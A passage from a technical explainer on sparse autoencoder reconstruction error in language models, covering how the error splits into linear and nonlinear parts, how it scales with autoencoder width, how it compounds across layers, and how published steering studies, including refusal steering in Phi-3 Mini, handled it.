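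If an SAE always missed the same directions, its error would be the component of the activation x along those directions, which is a purely linear function of x. Uniform shrinkage would also produce a linear error. If every reconstruction were 0.9x, the error would be 0.1x. Engels and colleagues ruled out uniform shrinkage as the main explanation by measuring the cosine similarity between the predicted error and the activation. It was about 0.5, whereas uniform shrinkage would have made it close to 1. This measurement does not rule out shrinkage that affects some features more than others.

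### Restoring each part of the error

Engels and colleagues tested whether both parts affect the language model by inserting SAEs into layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B and adding back one part of the error at a time. The later layers received either x̂ + B x or x̂ plus the nonlinear error. The researchers measured how much of the rise in loss each addition removed and compared this with the size of the restored part.

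For both parts, the loss recovered was roughly proportional to the part's share of the missing variance, though perhaps slightly higher than expected for the linear part. This is evidence against both the idea that the nonlinear part is harmless noise in directions that don't affect the model's output and the idea that a small nonlinear part causes most of the damage. The test measured only average loss at one layer, so one part could still matter much more for particular tasks.

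### Does the nonlinear error contain unlearned features?

If the nonlinear error consisted mostly of unlearned features, a large enough SAE could learn them. Engels and colleagues argue from three pieces of evidence that the nonlinear error contains fewer unlearned features than the linear error does.

Across 329 SAEs, a linear function of the activation predicted the squared length of the nonlinear error less well than that of the linear error. By the argument about perpendicular features, this suggests that the nonlinear error is less like a sum of features. But features with overlapping directions or variable strengths would also make the squared length harder to predict this way.

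Engels and colleagues chose an SAE with 16,000 latents whose linear and nonlinear errors were about equal in size, and trained a new SAE to reconstruct each part. The fraction of variance unexplained was 0.59 for the nonlinear error and 0.54 for the linear error. The nonlinear error was therefore harder to reconstruct, as expected, but only slightly. The new SAE still explained 41% of the variance in the nonlinear error, so this part has some sparse structure.

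To score how easy each new latent is to interpret, a language model wrote a description of it and then used the description to predict where the latent would be active. The latents for the linear error scored about five percentage points higher. The score measures how well a language model can describe a latent in words, so an unlearned feature could be real and important but score low because it is hard to describe.

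All three comparisons also favour the linear error by construction. If an activation is a sum of a few features, multiplying it by B gives a sum of the same features with altered directions. The linear error therefore keeps whatever sparse structure the activation has, while the nonlinear error may not. Together, the results support the claim that the nonlinear error contains fewer unlearned features than the linear error, but not the claim that it contains few.

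Engels and colleagues also tested the method on artificial data. They used an SAE's reconstructions as the activations, hid some of the latents to imitate unlearned features, and added noise to the SAE's output to imitate introduced error. The estimate of introduced error from the nonlinear part correlated at 0.90 with the added noise. But when they repeated the test with sums of random directions, the method failed even without noise. Its accuracy therefore depends on how a real model arranges its features, which is only partly known.

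*Resurrecting the Salmon* provides some independent support for the idea that linear error consists largely of unlearned features. Its SAEs for layer 20 of the Gemma 2 models were trained only on medical questions and answers. On medical text, they explained 15–20% more variance than Gemma Scope SAEs of the same size, and the remaining error was less linear. This fits the idea because an SAE trained on a narrow subject can learn more of the features it needs. However, the difference may also arise because medical text is unlike most of the Gemma Scope SAEs' training data.

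### How the error changes with SAE width

Adding latents reduces the total error, but in the middle layers that Engels and colleagues studied, it hardly affected the nonlinear part. At layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, the nonlinear error was a roughly constant share of the activation's variance for SAEs with a similar L0, even when one had many times more latents than another. For example, a small SAE might leave 30% of the variance unexplained and a larger one 20%, with nonlinear error accounting for 15% of the total variance in both. In some other layers, the nonlinear error fell slightly as latents were added, although there were too few SAEs to be sure.

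Large SAEs also had high error on the same tokens as small ones. Multiplying a small SAE's squared error on each token by a single constant predicted a larger SAE's error on that token well, though less well as the difference in size grew. A researcher can therefore use a small SAE to find text that a larger one is likely to reconstruct badly.

Gao and colleagues had already found that a formula with a constant term best described the error of SAEs for GPT-4:

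error = A n^−α + B

Here n is the number of latents, and A and α describe the part that more latents can reduce. B is a number here, not the matrix above, and A, α and B all depend on L0. At an L0 of 50, α was 0.181, so doubling the number of latents reduces the first term by about 12%. Gao and colleagues suggested that B might reflect parts of the activation with little sparse structure, such as noise.

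*The Geometric Wall* extends this analysis from one layer of GPT-4 to all 68 layers of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, using 844 Gemma Scope SAEs. It relates the error to the intrinsic dimension of the activations at each layer, which is the number of independent ways they can vary locally, and to their curvature, which is how quickly they bend away from a flat surface. Combinations of a few latents form a flat surface, so they can match a curved one only over a short distance.

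In Gemma 2 9B, curvature alone accounted for 93% of the variation in α between layers. But curvature and intrinsic dimension tend to rise and fall together in a real model, so the authors trained SAEs on 150 artificial surfaces to separate their effects. Intrinsic dimension explained 82% of the variation in how fast the error fell with width, and curvature only 9%. Curvature explained 51% of the variation in the error that remained in the widest SAEs, and intrinsic dimension 23%. The SAEs reconstructed flat surfaces almost perfectly. The authors conclude that curvature mainly raises the constant B. In real models, a high B flattens the measured curve, which makes α look smaller than it is.

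The evidence for such a limit in real models is weaker. Most layers had SAEs of only two widths, which is too few to estimate B, so estimates exist for only six layers. Among those six, layers with higher curvature and intrinsic dimension had a higher B. Training length also differed between widths. The results show that some error falls very slowly over the available range of widths, but not that it would remain in an SAE of unlimited width.

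Curvature is a plausible source of the constant nonlinear error, but the tests by Engels and colleagues can't distinguish it from introduced error or from dense structure that shares directions with the learned features. Allowing more latents to be active reduces the nonlinear error, but it can make individual latents harder to understand or edit. In an artificial test by Bhalla and colleagues, SAEs represented each manifold most compactly with about four active latents. With more, they spread the same manifold over many redundant latents, so no single one had a clear meaning.

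## Do errors build up when several layers are replaced at once?

Most of the results so far come from replacing activations at a single layer. Some experiments need several SAEs in the model at once, for example to find out which early latents a later latent depends on. Each later SAE then receives activations that earlier ones have changed. The combined damage can be far greater than the damage measured at any single layer, but it can also be smaller than the sum of the single-layer measurements.

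### How an error reaches the next SAE

Suppose a researcher splices in one SAE at an early layer and another at a later layer. The layers in between receive the early reconstruction instead of the original activation, so their results change too. Write x for the later layer's activation in the unaltered model, x′ for the activation that now arrives there, and SAE(x′) for the later SAE's reconstruction of it. The total error at the later layer has two parts:

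x − SAE(x′) = (x − x′) + (x′ − SAE(x′))

total error = inherited error + new error

The new error may be larger than usual because the later SAE never received activations like x′ in training.

Take the toy activation (4, 2, 1) again, which the early SAE reconstructs as (4, 1.2, 1.6), and assume that the layers in between pass it on unchanged. The result depends on the later SAE's latents:

- If they are the same as the early SAE's, it reconstructs (4, 1.2, 1.6) exactly. There is no new error, and the total squared error is 1, the same as with either SAE alone.
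- If their directions are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), the later SAE outputs (4, 1.2, 0). The new error is (0, 0, 1.6), with a squared length of 2.56. On the clean activation it would have been only 1. Part of the new error cancels part of the inherited error, so the total is (0, 0.8, 1), with a squared length of 1.64.

The researchers who tested the early GPT-2 small SAEs on long passages also measured how errors spread between layers. They replaced the residual stream at one layer, recorded the altered activations at every later layer, and ran each through that layer's SAE. They used only the first 100 tokens of each passage to stay within the SAEs' training length.

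Replacing an earlier layer usually increased both the reconstruction error and the number of active latents in later SAEs. Layer 9 was the worst affected, whichever earlier layer the testers replaced. Replacing layer 2 also affected layer 3 particularly badly. Most replacements made later activations slightly shorter, but replacing layer 0 made them longer.

The rise in L0 suggests that later SAEs use some of their latents to represent earlier SAEs' mistakes. The testers wondered whether layer 9 performs some essential function that all the earlier SAEs fail to capture, but they did not claim to understand the pattern. They measured only the new error each later SAE made in reconstructing the altered activation, not how much of the inherited error remained or how much worse the model's predictions became with both SAEs in place.

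### Teacher-forced and sequential replacement

Researchers can replace several layers in two ways, which differ in what each SAE receives:

- In teacher-forced replacement, they first run the unaltered model and record its activations. Each SAE then reconstructs a clean activation, whatever the other SAEs have done.
- In sequential replacement, each SAE reconstructs the activation that reaches it in the altered model, including the effects of all earlier replacements.

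Teacher-forced replacement measures how well the SAEs reconstruct familiar inputs. For an experiment that uses several SAEs, sequential replacement is more relevant because it measures how well they work together.

A low teacher-forced loss can be especially misleading for the residual stream. In the toy case with different latents, the later SAE would read the clean activation and output (4, 2, 0), which contains none of the early SAE's error. Replacing the stream at every token overwrites everything that earlier layers passed on, so for ordinary SAEs, the teacher-forced loss with four layers replaced is the same as with only the last of the four replaced. With MLP and attention outputs, the error stays in the stream because the model adds each reconstruction to it.

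Sequential damage can grow very quickly. *SAE regularization produces more interpretable models* uses the term "compound cross-entropy loss increase" for the damage from replacing the residual stream at every layer. Chen and colleagues measured the loss of Llama-3.1-8B with several SAEs from the Llama Scope suite in place, spaced evenly through the network:

| Number of SAEs | Layers | Loss |
|---|---|---|
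| 3 | 10, 20, 30 | 3.55 |
| 5 | 6, 12, 18, 24, 30 | almost 10 |
| 7 | 4, 8, 12, 16, 20, 24, 28 | 7.83 |

With five SAEs, the model predicted tokens less well than one that ignores context and uses only each token's overall frequency. Seven SAEs did less damage than five, so the choice of layers matters as well as their number. Layer 30 alone cannot explain the result, because the set of three SAEs also includes it.

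Errors can accumulate in other kinds of model too. *DifFRACT* (2026) replaces all 32 MLPs in an image generator with simpler networks. It warns that a small error in each block can compound over many layers and four rounds of processing into a substantially different image, so it also tests all the replacements together.

### Training later SAEs on what is new

The residual stream carries information forward, so SAEs trained separately at several layers learn much of the same information repeatedly. An affine map, which is a linear map plus a constant, can predict a large part of a later activation from an earlier one. *ReSAE* uses such a map and trains the later SAE only on the remainder:

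r = x(later) − (A x(early) + c)

The matrix A and the constant c come from a regression on 500,000 tokens. To reconstruct the full activation, the method adds the SAE's estimate of the remainder, r̂, to a prediction from the earlier reconstruction:

x̂(later) = A x̂(early) + c + r̂

During sequential replacement, it also subtracts A x̂(early) + c from the incoming activation and passes the remainder to the SAE. This keeps the SAE's input closer to its training inputs.

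For example, suppose the early activation is a single number, 10, the map multiplies it by 0.9, and the layers in between add 2 that the map does not predict. The later activation is then 9 + 2 = 11. If the early SAE reconstructs 10 as 9, the later activation becomes 8.1 + 2 = 10.1. An ordinary SAE at the later layer receives 10.1 instead of 11, while the residualized SAE (ReSAE) receives 10.1 − 8.1 = 2, exactly as in training. If the ReSAE reconstructs the 2 perfectly, the method outputs 8.1 + 2 = 10.1. This output still contains the inherited error of 0.9, but no further error from giving the SAE an unfamiliar input.

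The main experiment replaced the residual stream of Pythia-1.4B at layers 0, 6, 12 and 18. Each SAE had 65,536 latents and was trained on 500 million tokens, with the number of active latents, k, set to 40, 80, 160 or 320. ReSAEs explained less of the variance in the original activations than ordinary SAEs did (78.0–86.4% compared with 82.3–90.2%), but with teacher forcing they gave a lower loss at every k. At k = 320, the ReSAE loss was 2.398, only 0.138 above the unaltered model's 2.260.

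The advantage was less consistent in sequential replacement. Ordinary SAEs did better at low k, and ReSAEs did better only at k = 160 and 320. *ReSAE* attributes this to a lack of capacity. If the code for the remainder is too sparse, the affine map cannot recover the information the SAE left out.

In Gemma 2 9B, with k fixed at 160, replacing four, five or seven layers between layers 2 and 26 raised the loss less with ReSAEs than with ordinary SAEs, under both sequential replacement and teacher forcing. Sequential replacement raised the loss by 0.743–1.093 with ReSAEs, roughly half the 1.591–2.371 with ordinary SAEs. With teacher forcing, ReSAEs raised it by only 0.026–0.058. Altered inputs therefore cause most of the remaining damage, even though ReSAEs are designed to reduce their effect. Fewer layers also meant wider spacing, so the experiments cannot separate the effect of the number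 of layers from that of the distance between them.

The comparison with ordinary SAEs is not quite even, because an ordinary reconstruction at layer 18 of Pythia uses k latents, whereas a ReSAE reconstruction adds contributions from all four SAEs and can use up to 4k. The extra latents could explain part of the improvement in loss, since the last reconstruction determines everything the remaining layers receive. Comparing ReSAEs at k = 80 with ordinary SAEs at k = 320 would help separate the benefit of removing predictable information from that of having more latents.

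Like ReSAEs, sparsified MLPs can combine lower explained variance with lower loss. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, replaced MLPs in Gemma 3 4B with versions that keep only the most active neurons, followed by a learned linear map. They compared these with transcoders, which resemble SAEs but predict an MLP's output from its input. The sparsified MLPs had a much higher FVU than the transcoders but a lower KL divergence. Extra terms in the reconstruction reduced the FVU without reducing the KL divergence. Part of the sparsified MLPs' advantage may come from training the linear map on KL divergence as well as FVU.

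A lower joint loss does not guarantee better edits across several layers. *ReSAE* also tests whether removing selected latents can make a classifier ignore a misleading attribute without losing useful information. When latents were removed at all four Pythia layers at once, ordinary SAEs scored higher than ReSAEs at every k (for example, −0.013 versus −0.124 at k = 160).

### Comparing joint damage with the sum

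*ReSAE* introduces a measure called overinteraction to test whether single-layer results predict the joint result:

overinteraction = joint rise in loss − sum of the single-layer rises

Suppose replacing layer 6 alone raises the loss by 0.3 and replacing layer 12 alone raises it by 0.5, for a sum of 0.8. If replacing both raises the loss by 0.6, the overinteraction is −0.2, and if it raises the loss by 1.1, the overinteraction is +0.3.

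When all four Pythia layers were replaced sequentially, ordinary SAEs had large negative overinteraction, especially at low k, meaning that they did much less damage together than the single-layer results would suggest. One likely reason is that SAEs at different layers lose some of the same information. If replacing either layer 6 or layer 12 removes the name of a character in a story, the sum of the single-layer losses counts that loss twice, even though replacing both layers removes the name only once. In the toy case with identical latents, the second replacement does no further damage.

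For k of 80 and above, ReSAEs had overinteraction much closer to zero than ordinary SAEs did, so their single-layer results predicted the joint loss better. This is useful for planning an experiment, but the damage can still be large. Overinteraction is also zero when two SAEs each raise the loss by 2 and together raise it by 4. At k = 80, ReSAEs did not have a lower sequential loss than ordinary SAEs.

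The quadratic formula for KL divergence shows why the joint effect can go either way. Let d₁ and d₂ be the changes that two replacements cause in the activation at some later layer, and suppose that the changes are small and simply add together. With F as the matrix of the model's sensitivity to each direction, the joint divergence is

½ (d₁ + d₂)ᵀ F (d₁ + d₂) = ½ d₁ᵀ F d₁ + ½ d₂ᵀ F d₂ + d₁ᵀ F d₂

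The last term is the overinteraction, measured in KL divergence instead of loss. If each change alone causes a divergence of 0.2, two identical changes together cause 0.8, twice the sum of their separate divergences. Two opposite changes cancel and cause none. If the changes affect the predictions in unrelated ways, the last term is zero and the joint divergence is 0.4.

### Replacements that depend on each other's errors

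There is also evidence that replacing several layers at once can do more damage than the sum of the damage from replacing each one alone. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) studied transcoders, which researchers also use to build replacement models for tracing circuits, in a language model with only four layers and 67 million parameters. They trained a transcoder for each MLP separately, leaving the rest of the model unaltered, to minimise the KL divergence between the model's original predictions and its predictions with that transcoder inserted.

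Replacing one MLP at a time raised the loss by an average of 0.13–0.19, depending on the number of active latents. Replacing all four together raised it by 0.56–0.99. The four separate increases add up to 0.52–0.76, so the combined increase exceeded their sum by about 0.04 at the lower end of the ranges and 0.23 at the upper end. These SAE-like networks replace MLP outputs, so their errors all remain in the residual stream. That may be why the result differs from Pythia's, where each reconstruction overwrites the stream.

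Bushnaq and colleagues also trained sets of four transcoders together. In some sets, each transcoder received clean inputs from the unaltered model, as in teacher-forced replacement. In others, it received inputs that the earlier transcoders had altered, as in sequential replacement. They then tested both kinds of set in both modes. The rises in loss were:

| Inputs in training | Tested on clean inputs | Tested on altered inputs |
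|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.18 at best | 2.9–3.5 |
| Altered | 1.6–2.2 | 0.32 at best |

Transcoders trained on clean inputs unsurprisingly fail on altered ones. It is more revealing that transcoders trained on altered inputs fail on clean ones, because the original MLPs receive clean inputs, and a transcoder that had learned to imitate its own MLP should do well on them. Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that the later transcoders had learned to compensate for systematic errors in the earlier ones. Together, the transcoders can then predict text fairly well even though they do not individually compute what the original layers compute. A low sequential loss therefore does not show that each transcoder is faithful to its own layer.

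Bushnaq and colleagues' own method divides the model's weight matrices into simple parts instead of approximating its activations. It raised the loss by about 0.32–0.42 whether they replaced one MLP or all four, and whether the inputs were clean or altered. The best transcoders raised the loss less in the mode they were trained for, by 0.23 in one comparison against 0.42 for the weight-based method. But a perfect copy of each MLP would give the same result in every mode, so the weight-based method's consistency is better evidence that it follows the original computation.

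## Do steering results reflect the feature or the altered model?

Steering means changing a model's behaviour by editing its activations while it runs. For example, a researcher might raise the value of a latent that seems to represent refusal and count how often the model then refuses harmful requests. If the SAE's reconstruction also replaces the original activation, both the edit to the latent and the loss of the error term can change the behaviour. Adding the error term back prevents that loss, but the edit itself can still disrupt the model in ways that have little to do with refusal.

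### Three ways to steer with a latent

Suppose latent i has the value fᵢ and the decoder direction dᵢ. Researchers steer with it in three main ways:

- Addition keeps the original activation and adds a multiple of the latent's direction. Later layers receive x + s dᵢ, where s is the strength.
- Clamping without the error fixes the latent at a chosen value v, which turns the list of latents f into an edited list f′. Later layers receive only the decoded result, D f′ + c.
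- Clamping with the error adds the original error term to the decoded result. Later layers receive D f′ + c + e.

The error term is e = x − x̂ = x − D f − c. Substituting this into the expression for clamping with the error gives

D f′ + c + x − D f − c = x + D (f′ − f)

If the reconstruction error e is added back after clamping, the reconstruction cancels out, leaving the original activation x plus the decoded change in the latents. Clamping a single latent from fᵢ to v then gives x + (v − fᵢ) dᵢ, where dᵢ is the latent's decoder direction. If v equals fᵢ, the model runs exactly as it did before, however badly the SAE reconstructs x. Clamping without adding the error back gives x + D (f′ − f) − e, where D is the decoder matrix and f and f′ are the latents before and after clamping. This alters the model even when the researcher leaves every latent unchanged.

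In the toy case, x is (4, 2, 1) and the second latent has the value 2 and the direction (0, 0.6, 0.8). Adding 5 times this direction, or clamping the latent to 5, has these results:

| Procedure | Later layers receive | Change from x |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | (4, 5, 5) | (0, 3, 4) |
| Clamping without the error | (4, 3, 4) | (0, 1, 3) |
| Clamping with the error | (4, 3.8, 3.4) | (0, 1.8, 2.4) |

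Addition moves the activation 5 units along the latent's direction, and clamping with the reconstruction error e added back moves it 3 units along the same direction. Without the error term, clamping also subtracts e, so the activation moves in a different direction.

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, steered Claude 3 Sonnet by clamping features in the sparse autoencoder's reconstruction of the residual stream, then adding the reconstruction error back unchanged. They did this at every token position.

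Clamping a latent with the error added back usually makes the same edit as addition, because most latents are inactive on most tokens. On those tokens fᵢ is zero, so clamping the latent to v adds exactly v dᵢ. Where the latent is already active, addition raises it by a further fixed amount, while clamping sets it to a fixed level. Clamping can also switch a latent off, which adding a fixed amount cannot do reliably.

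A third kind of edit multiplies the latent by a factor m, which adds (m − 1) fᵢ dᵢ and changes nothing where the latent is inactive. *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) applies this edit to models that control robots and keeps the reconstruction error. In separate runs, it replaces the activation with the unedited reconstruction to check how well the SAE preserves the robot's behaviour.

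### What the kept error leaves in place

An edit that keeps the reconstruction error may remove only part of a concept. Suppose a concept contributes 10 times a direction d to the activation x, but the encoder gives its latent a value of only 8, perhaps because of shrinkage. The reconstruction contains 8d and the error contains the other 2d. Setting the latent to zero and keeping the error gives x − 8d, so a fifth of the concept's contribution remains.

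If later layers respond more to the concept's presence than to its strength, the model may behave almost as before. The researcher could then wrongly conclude that the model does not use the concept. Clamping a latent upwards has the same offset, so a clamp to 10 produces a real strength of 12.

Dropping the error would remove the remaining 2d, but also everything else the SAE failed to reconstruct. Clamping the latent to −2 would work in this example, and Templeton and colleagues do sometimes use negative values. However, the researcher would have to know the concept's true strength, which the SAE does not provide. Another option is to remove everything along d:

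x − (x · d) d

for a d of length 1. This also removes part of any other feature whose direction overlaps with d, and it misses any part of the concept that lies in other directions. The web-text SAEs that spread refusal over dozens of latents show that this can be a large part. A failed attempt to remove a behaviour by zeroing one latent is therefore weak evidence that the concept does not matter.

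The kept error also comes from the unedited activation. Suppose a text is about a hospital ward, and the SAE has a latent for hospitals but none for wards, so the information about wards is in the error. If a researcher sets the hospital latent to zero, later layers receive information about a ward but not about a hospital, a combination that may never occur in ordinary text.

Engels and colleagues found that the error is partly a linear function of the activation, so changing the topic of the text would usually change the error too, but this kind of edit holds the error fixed. The experiment correctly measures the effect of the edit, but that effect can differ from how the model would behave if the concept were absent from the text.

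### Edits outside the normal range

Templeton and colleagues found that to get an interesting result, they usually had to clamp a latent outside the range of values it took in the SAE's training data. They suspect this is because a concept normally activates several related latents together, while their edit changes only one. They typically tried values between −10 and 10 times the latent's observed maximum. At around 100 times the maximum, the model typically produced nonsense, such as the same token repeated indefinitely.

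The edit can therefore be a much larger disturbance than the reconstruction error. For example, if a latent has a maximum activation of 5 and a direction of length 1, clamping it to ten times its maximum adds a vector of length 50 on every token where it was inactive. If the SAE's error has a length of 10, the edit moves the model's activation five times as far as splicing in the SAE would, so adding the error back removes only the smaller disturbance.

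As with reconstruction errors, researchers can check whether size alone explains the damage by making a change of the same length along a random direction or with a randomly chosen latent. Testing several strengths also helps, because an effect that appears within the latent's normal range is easier to attribute to the concept than one that appears only far outside it.

### A control with four conditions

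To separate the effect of the edit from the effect of splicing, a researcher can test the model with and without the edit, and with and without the error. The accuracies here are invented for illustration:

| | Error kept | Error dropped |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | 70% (original model) | 62% (spliced only) |
| Latent clamped | 66% | 55% |

The costs, in percentage points, are:

cost of splicing = 70 − 62 = 8

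cost of steering = 70 − 66 = 4

total cost = 70 − 55 = 15

interaction = 15 − 8 − 4 = 3

Comparing only the original model with the steered model that omits the reconstruction error would overstate the effect of steering as a 15-point loss, since 8 of those points are lost without any steering. Comparing the steered and unsteered models that both omit the error gives a loss of 62 − 55 = 7 points. This is closer, but still 3 points more than steering causes in the original model, because the spliced model is more sensitive to the edit.

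The interaction can also be negative, meaning that splicing and steering together reduce accuracy by less than the sum of their separate reductions. This happens when both make the model fail on the same questions, or when accuracy nears chance and can't fall much further.

Estimates of the interaction are noisy because they combine four scores. With 1,000 questions, each score in the example has a standard error of about 1.5 points. If the four runs were independent, the standard error of the interaction would be about 3 points, so an interaction of 3 points could easily be due to chance. Using the same questions in every condition and comparing the answers question by question usually makes the estimate more precise.

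Researchers should measure the behaviour they want to change under the same four conditions. For instance, splicing alone might make a model refuse more often, and a researcher who left out the spliced-only condition would attribute that increase to the latent.

Addition, and clamping with the error kept, need fewer controls because they leave the model unaltered when the edit strength is zero. The original model is the right baseline for both, and the spliced-only condition is mainly useful for comparison with studies that dropped the error. Clamping code can be checked easily by running it with the error kept and no edit, which should reproduce the original model's output apart from small rounding differences.

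### How published studies handled the error

Four studies with different conclusions show why these details matter. In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues, 2024), steering made chat models refuse more harmful requests but lowered their benchmark scores. *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark on which SAE steering did much worse than prompting. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) dispute that conclusion in *Steering LLMs?*. In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) found that SAE steering corrected none of a model's clinical errors.

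| Study | Procedure | Error term | Unsteered model with the SAE spliced in |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues, Phi-3 Mini | Clamping | Kept | Tested on three benchmarks |
| O'Brien and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B | Clamping | Not stated separately | Not reported |
| Wu and colleagues, main results | Addition | Never removed | Not reported |
| Wu and colleagues, extra test | Clamping | Kept | Not reported |
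| Jørgensen and Hansen | Clamping | Kept | Not reported |
| Basu and colleagues | Clamping | Not stated | Not reported |

These entries follow the written methods, which the code may not match in every detail.

### Refusal in Phi-3 Mini and Llama 3.1 8B

O'Brien and colleagues trained a TopK SAE with 24,576 latents on the residual stream after layer 6 of Phi-3 Mini, a small chat model from Microsoft. To find refusal latents, they recorded which latents were active while the model refused to write a manual for making a Molotov cocktail. They tested 52 candidates on a sample of 250 prompts and chose the one that most increased refusals of harmful prompts.

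The table shows, in percent, the effect of clamping this latent to 10 or 12. The refusal rates are for WildGuard, a test set that includes harmful requests disguised as role-play or hypothetical questions. GSM8K consists of school maths problems that the model solves step by step.

| Condition | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused | MMLU | TruthfulQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
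| Original model | 58.3 | 6.0 | 68.8 | 65.0 | 82.5 |
| Spliced, not steered | – | – | 66.5 | 66.3 | 85.7 |
| Clamped to 10, error kept | 90.7 | 40.6 | 58.6 | 60.1 | 70.0 |
| Clamped to 12, error kept | 96.0 | 68.4 | 36.0 | 53.8 | 35.6 |

O'Brien and colleagues do not state whether they added the autoencoder's reconstruction error back into the spliced model's activations. The 2.3-point gap on MMLU between the original and spliced models suggests that they did not, because adding the error back would have left the model unchanged.

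The steered runs added the reconstruction error back, so poor reconstruction cannot explain their lower scores. An appendix describes this step as optional, which leaves the procedure slightly uncertain, but the conclusion hardly depends on it. Splicing in the autoencoder without steering lowered the MMLU score by 2.3 points, while the total loss at a clamp of 12 was 32.8 points. On the other two benchmarks, the spliced model scored slightly higher than the original. Almost all of the damage therefore comes from the edit. The size of any interaction between steering and reconstruction error is unknown because no run was steered without adding the error back.

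O'Brien and colleagues found no refusals in the steered model's benchmark answers, so refusals don't explain its lower scores. On MMLU, it chose option C far more often than the original model did. They suggest in the abstract that refusal features may be deeply entangled with general abilities. Their follow-up points to a more general problem, because clamping a latent for Western philosophy, which is unrelated to safety, could lower the benchmark scores even more. With that latent clamped, the model claimed in one answer that Alan Turing had created the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles. Steering with a random direction of the same length would have shown whether the harm depends on the concept at all.

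Multiplying the refusal latent instead of clamping it makes the edit largest where the encoder already detects some sign of the concept. Multiplying by 100 slightly increased refusals of harmless prompts and left the benchmark scores unchanged. Above a factor of 500, MMLU accuracy fell sharply, even though the edit was limited to tokens with some existing signal.

Two edits can also interact. On GSM8K, clamping a second refusal latent to 12 lowered accuracy by 5.6 points, and clamping the main one lowered it by 46.9. Clamping both lowered it by 74.2 points, 21.6 more than the sum of the separate losses. On MMLU, the combined loss was slightly smaller than the sum, probably because accuracy had already fallen to 26%, about the level of guessing.

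Weaker edits gave a better trade-off between safety and accuracy. O'Brien and colleagues tested the model against attacks that add an optimised string of characters to a harmful request. Clamping both latents to only 4 reduced the success rate of these attacks from 53.8% to 13.0%. The model scored 65.8% on MMLU and 84.5% on GSM8K, both close to the original scores.

Steering only when a separate classifier flags a prompt as unsafe also limits side effects, because the model skips the SAE on all other prompts and so avoids the effects of both splicing and the edit. Refusals of harmful WildGuard prompts rose less than with constant steering (27.6 percentage points rather than 37.7) because the classifier missed some harmful prompts.

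For Llama 3.1 8B, there is no spliced-only control, but the scores at different clamp values provide a substitute. If the runs had dropped the error, the cost of splicing would have been present even at the lowest clamp. These are the results for one of the two latents:

| Clamp value | MMLU | TruthfulQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.0 | 68.7 | 78.9 |
| 0.5 | 67.6 | 69.4 | 83.3 |
| 2.0 | 63.4 | 67.3 | 76.6 |
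| 2.5 | 59.1 | 64.6 | 60.7 |
| 3.0 | 53.1 | 60.3 | 7.1 |
| 4.0 | 40.0 | 53.5 | 0.4 |

At a steering strength of 0.5, the scores are about as good as the original model's, so splicing must have had little or no effect, unless the weak edit happened to offset it. The collapse at higher strengths comes mainly from the edit. Scores drop much more suddenly in step-by-step maths than in multiple-choice questions, so a study that tested only MMLU could have chosen a strength that makes the model nearly useless for reasoning.

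### AxBench and its critics

AxBench tests how well different methods can make a model write about a given concept while it follows an unrelated instruction. Wu and colleagues used 500 concepts at each of two layers in the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B and 9B. A language model gave each response three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of these ratings, which is zero if any of them is zero. A weak edit that leaves out the concept therefore scores as badly as a strong one that produces gibberish.

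The average scores for some of the methods were:

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 |
| LoRA, which fine-tunes a small set of added weights | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, which learns one direction from labelled examples | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.239 |
| SAE latent, addition | 0.165 |
| SAE latent, clamping with the error | 0.088 |

Difference in means uses the same recipe as the refusal direction.

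The AxBench scores are evidence about the chosen steering directions and strengths, not about reconstruction quality, because none of the tests discarded the SAE's reconstruction error. Steering by addition never replaces the activation with a reconstruction, and the clamping test kept the error. Stronger edits also made responses follow the instruction less well for every steering method, including those that do not use an SAE.

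The gap between addition and clamping is surprising because, at equal strength, the two edits should be identical wherever the latent is inactive. Wu and colleagues also report that weak clamps affected the model much as strong ones did. Their formulas for clamping omit the encoder's offset and threshold, perhaps only for brevity. If their code omits them too, it subtracts a value that is rarely zero even when the latent is inactive, so the edit's real strength varies from token to token. This could explain the gap, as could a difference in the strengths they tested. Either way, the low clamping score is not good evidence that keeping the error makes steering worse.

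Wu and colleagues took the concepts from automatically generated descriptions of the latents, and acknowledge that poor descriptions partly explain the poor SAE results. When they instead chose the latent that best detected each concept in labelled examples, the steering score fell slightly, from 0.165 to 0.157.

One reason may be that detecting a concept is different from producing it. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) distinguishes latents that capture patterns in the input from latents with an understandable effect on the output, and finds that few score highly on both. Removing latents with low output scores improved SAE steering by a factor of two to three and made it competitive with supervised methods.

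Jørgensen and Hansen changed both the descriptions and the choice of latents. They matched latents in Gemma 2 9B with the tags users give posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, and kept the 50 best matches with a high enough output score. For several sites, steering with these latents scored about as well as AxBench's LoRA baseline. Steering still scored below prompting, whose score also rose with the simpler descriptions.

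This improvement must come mostly from the latents and their descriptions, not from better treatment of the error. Jørgensen and Hansen got scores largely consistent with AxBench's when they used the same error-preserving procedure on 100 random latents with their existing descriptions. They also present choosing a separate strength for each latent as a departure from AxBench, but Wu and colleagues report doing the same for each concept.

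It is less clear how much the output score contributes. Removing it from the selection made only a modest difference in Jørgensen and Hansen's experiments, whereas Arad and colleagues found a large benefit from using it. The matching with tags may already have excluded many of the latents that filtering by output score would remove.

AxBench tests how well researchers can steer with latents and their automatic descriptions, while the reply tests well-chosen latents for concepts that the SAE already represents well. Good results on 50 selected matches don't show that an SAE has a suitable latent for every concept a user might request.

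An earlier comparison by Templeton and colleagues favoured SAEs. In five of seven cases, clamping a latent steered Claude 3 Sonnet usefully and a difference-in-means vector did not. But they selected cases where the latent already worked, and built each vector from only one or two examples of each kind. They note that other methods might do as well or better with more data. In AxBench, which used 144 labelled examples per concept, difference in means outperformed SAEs.

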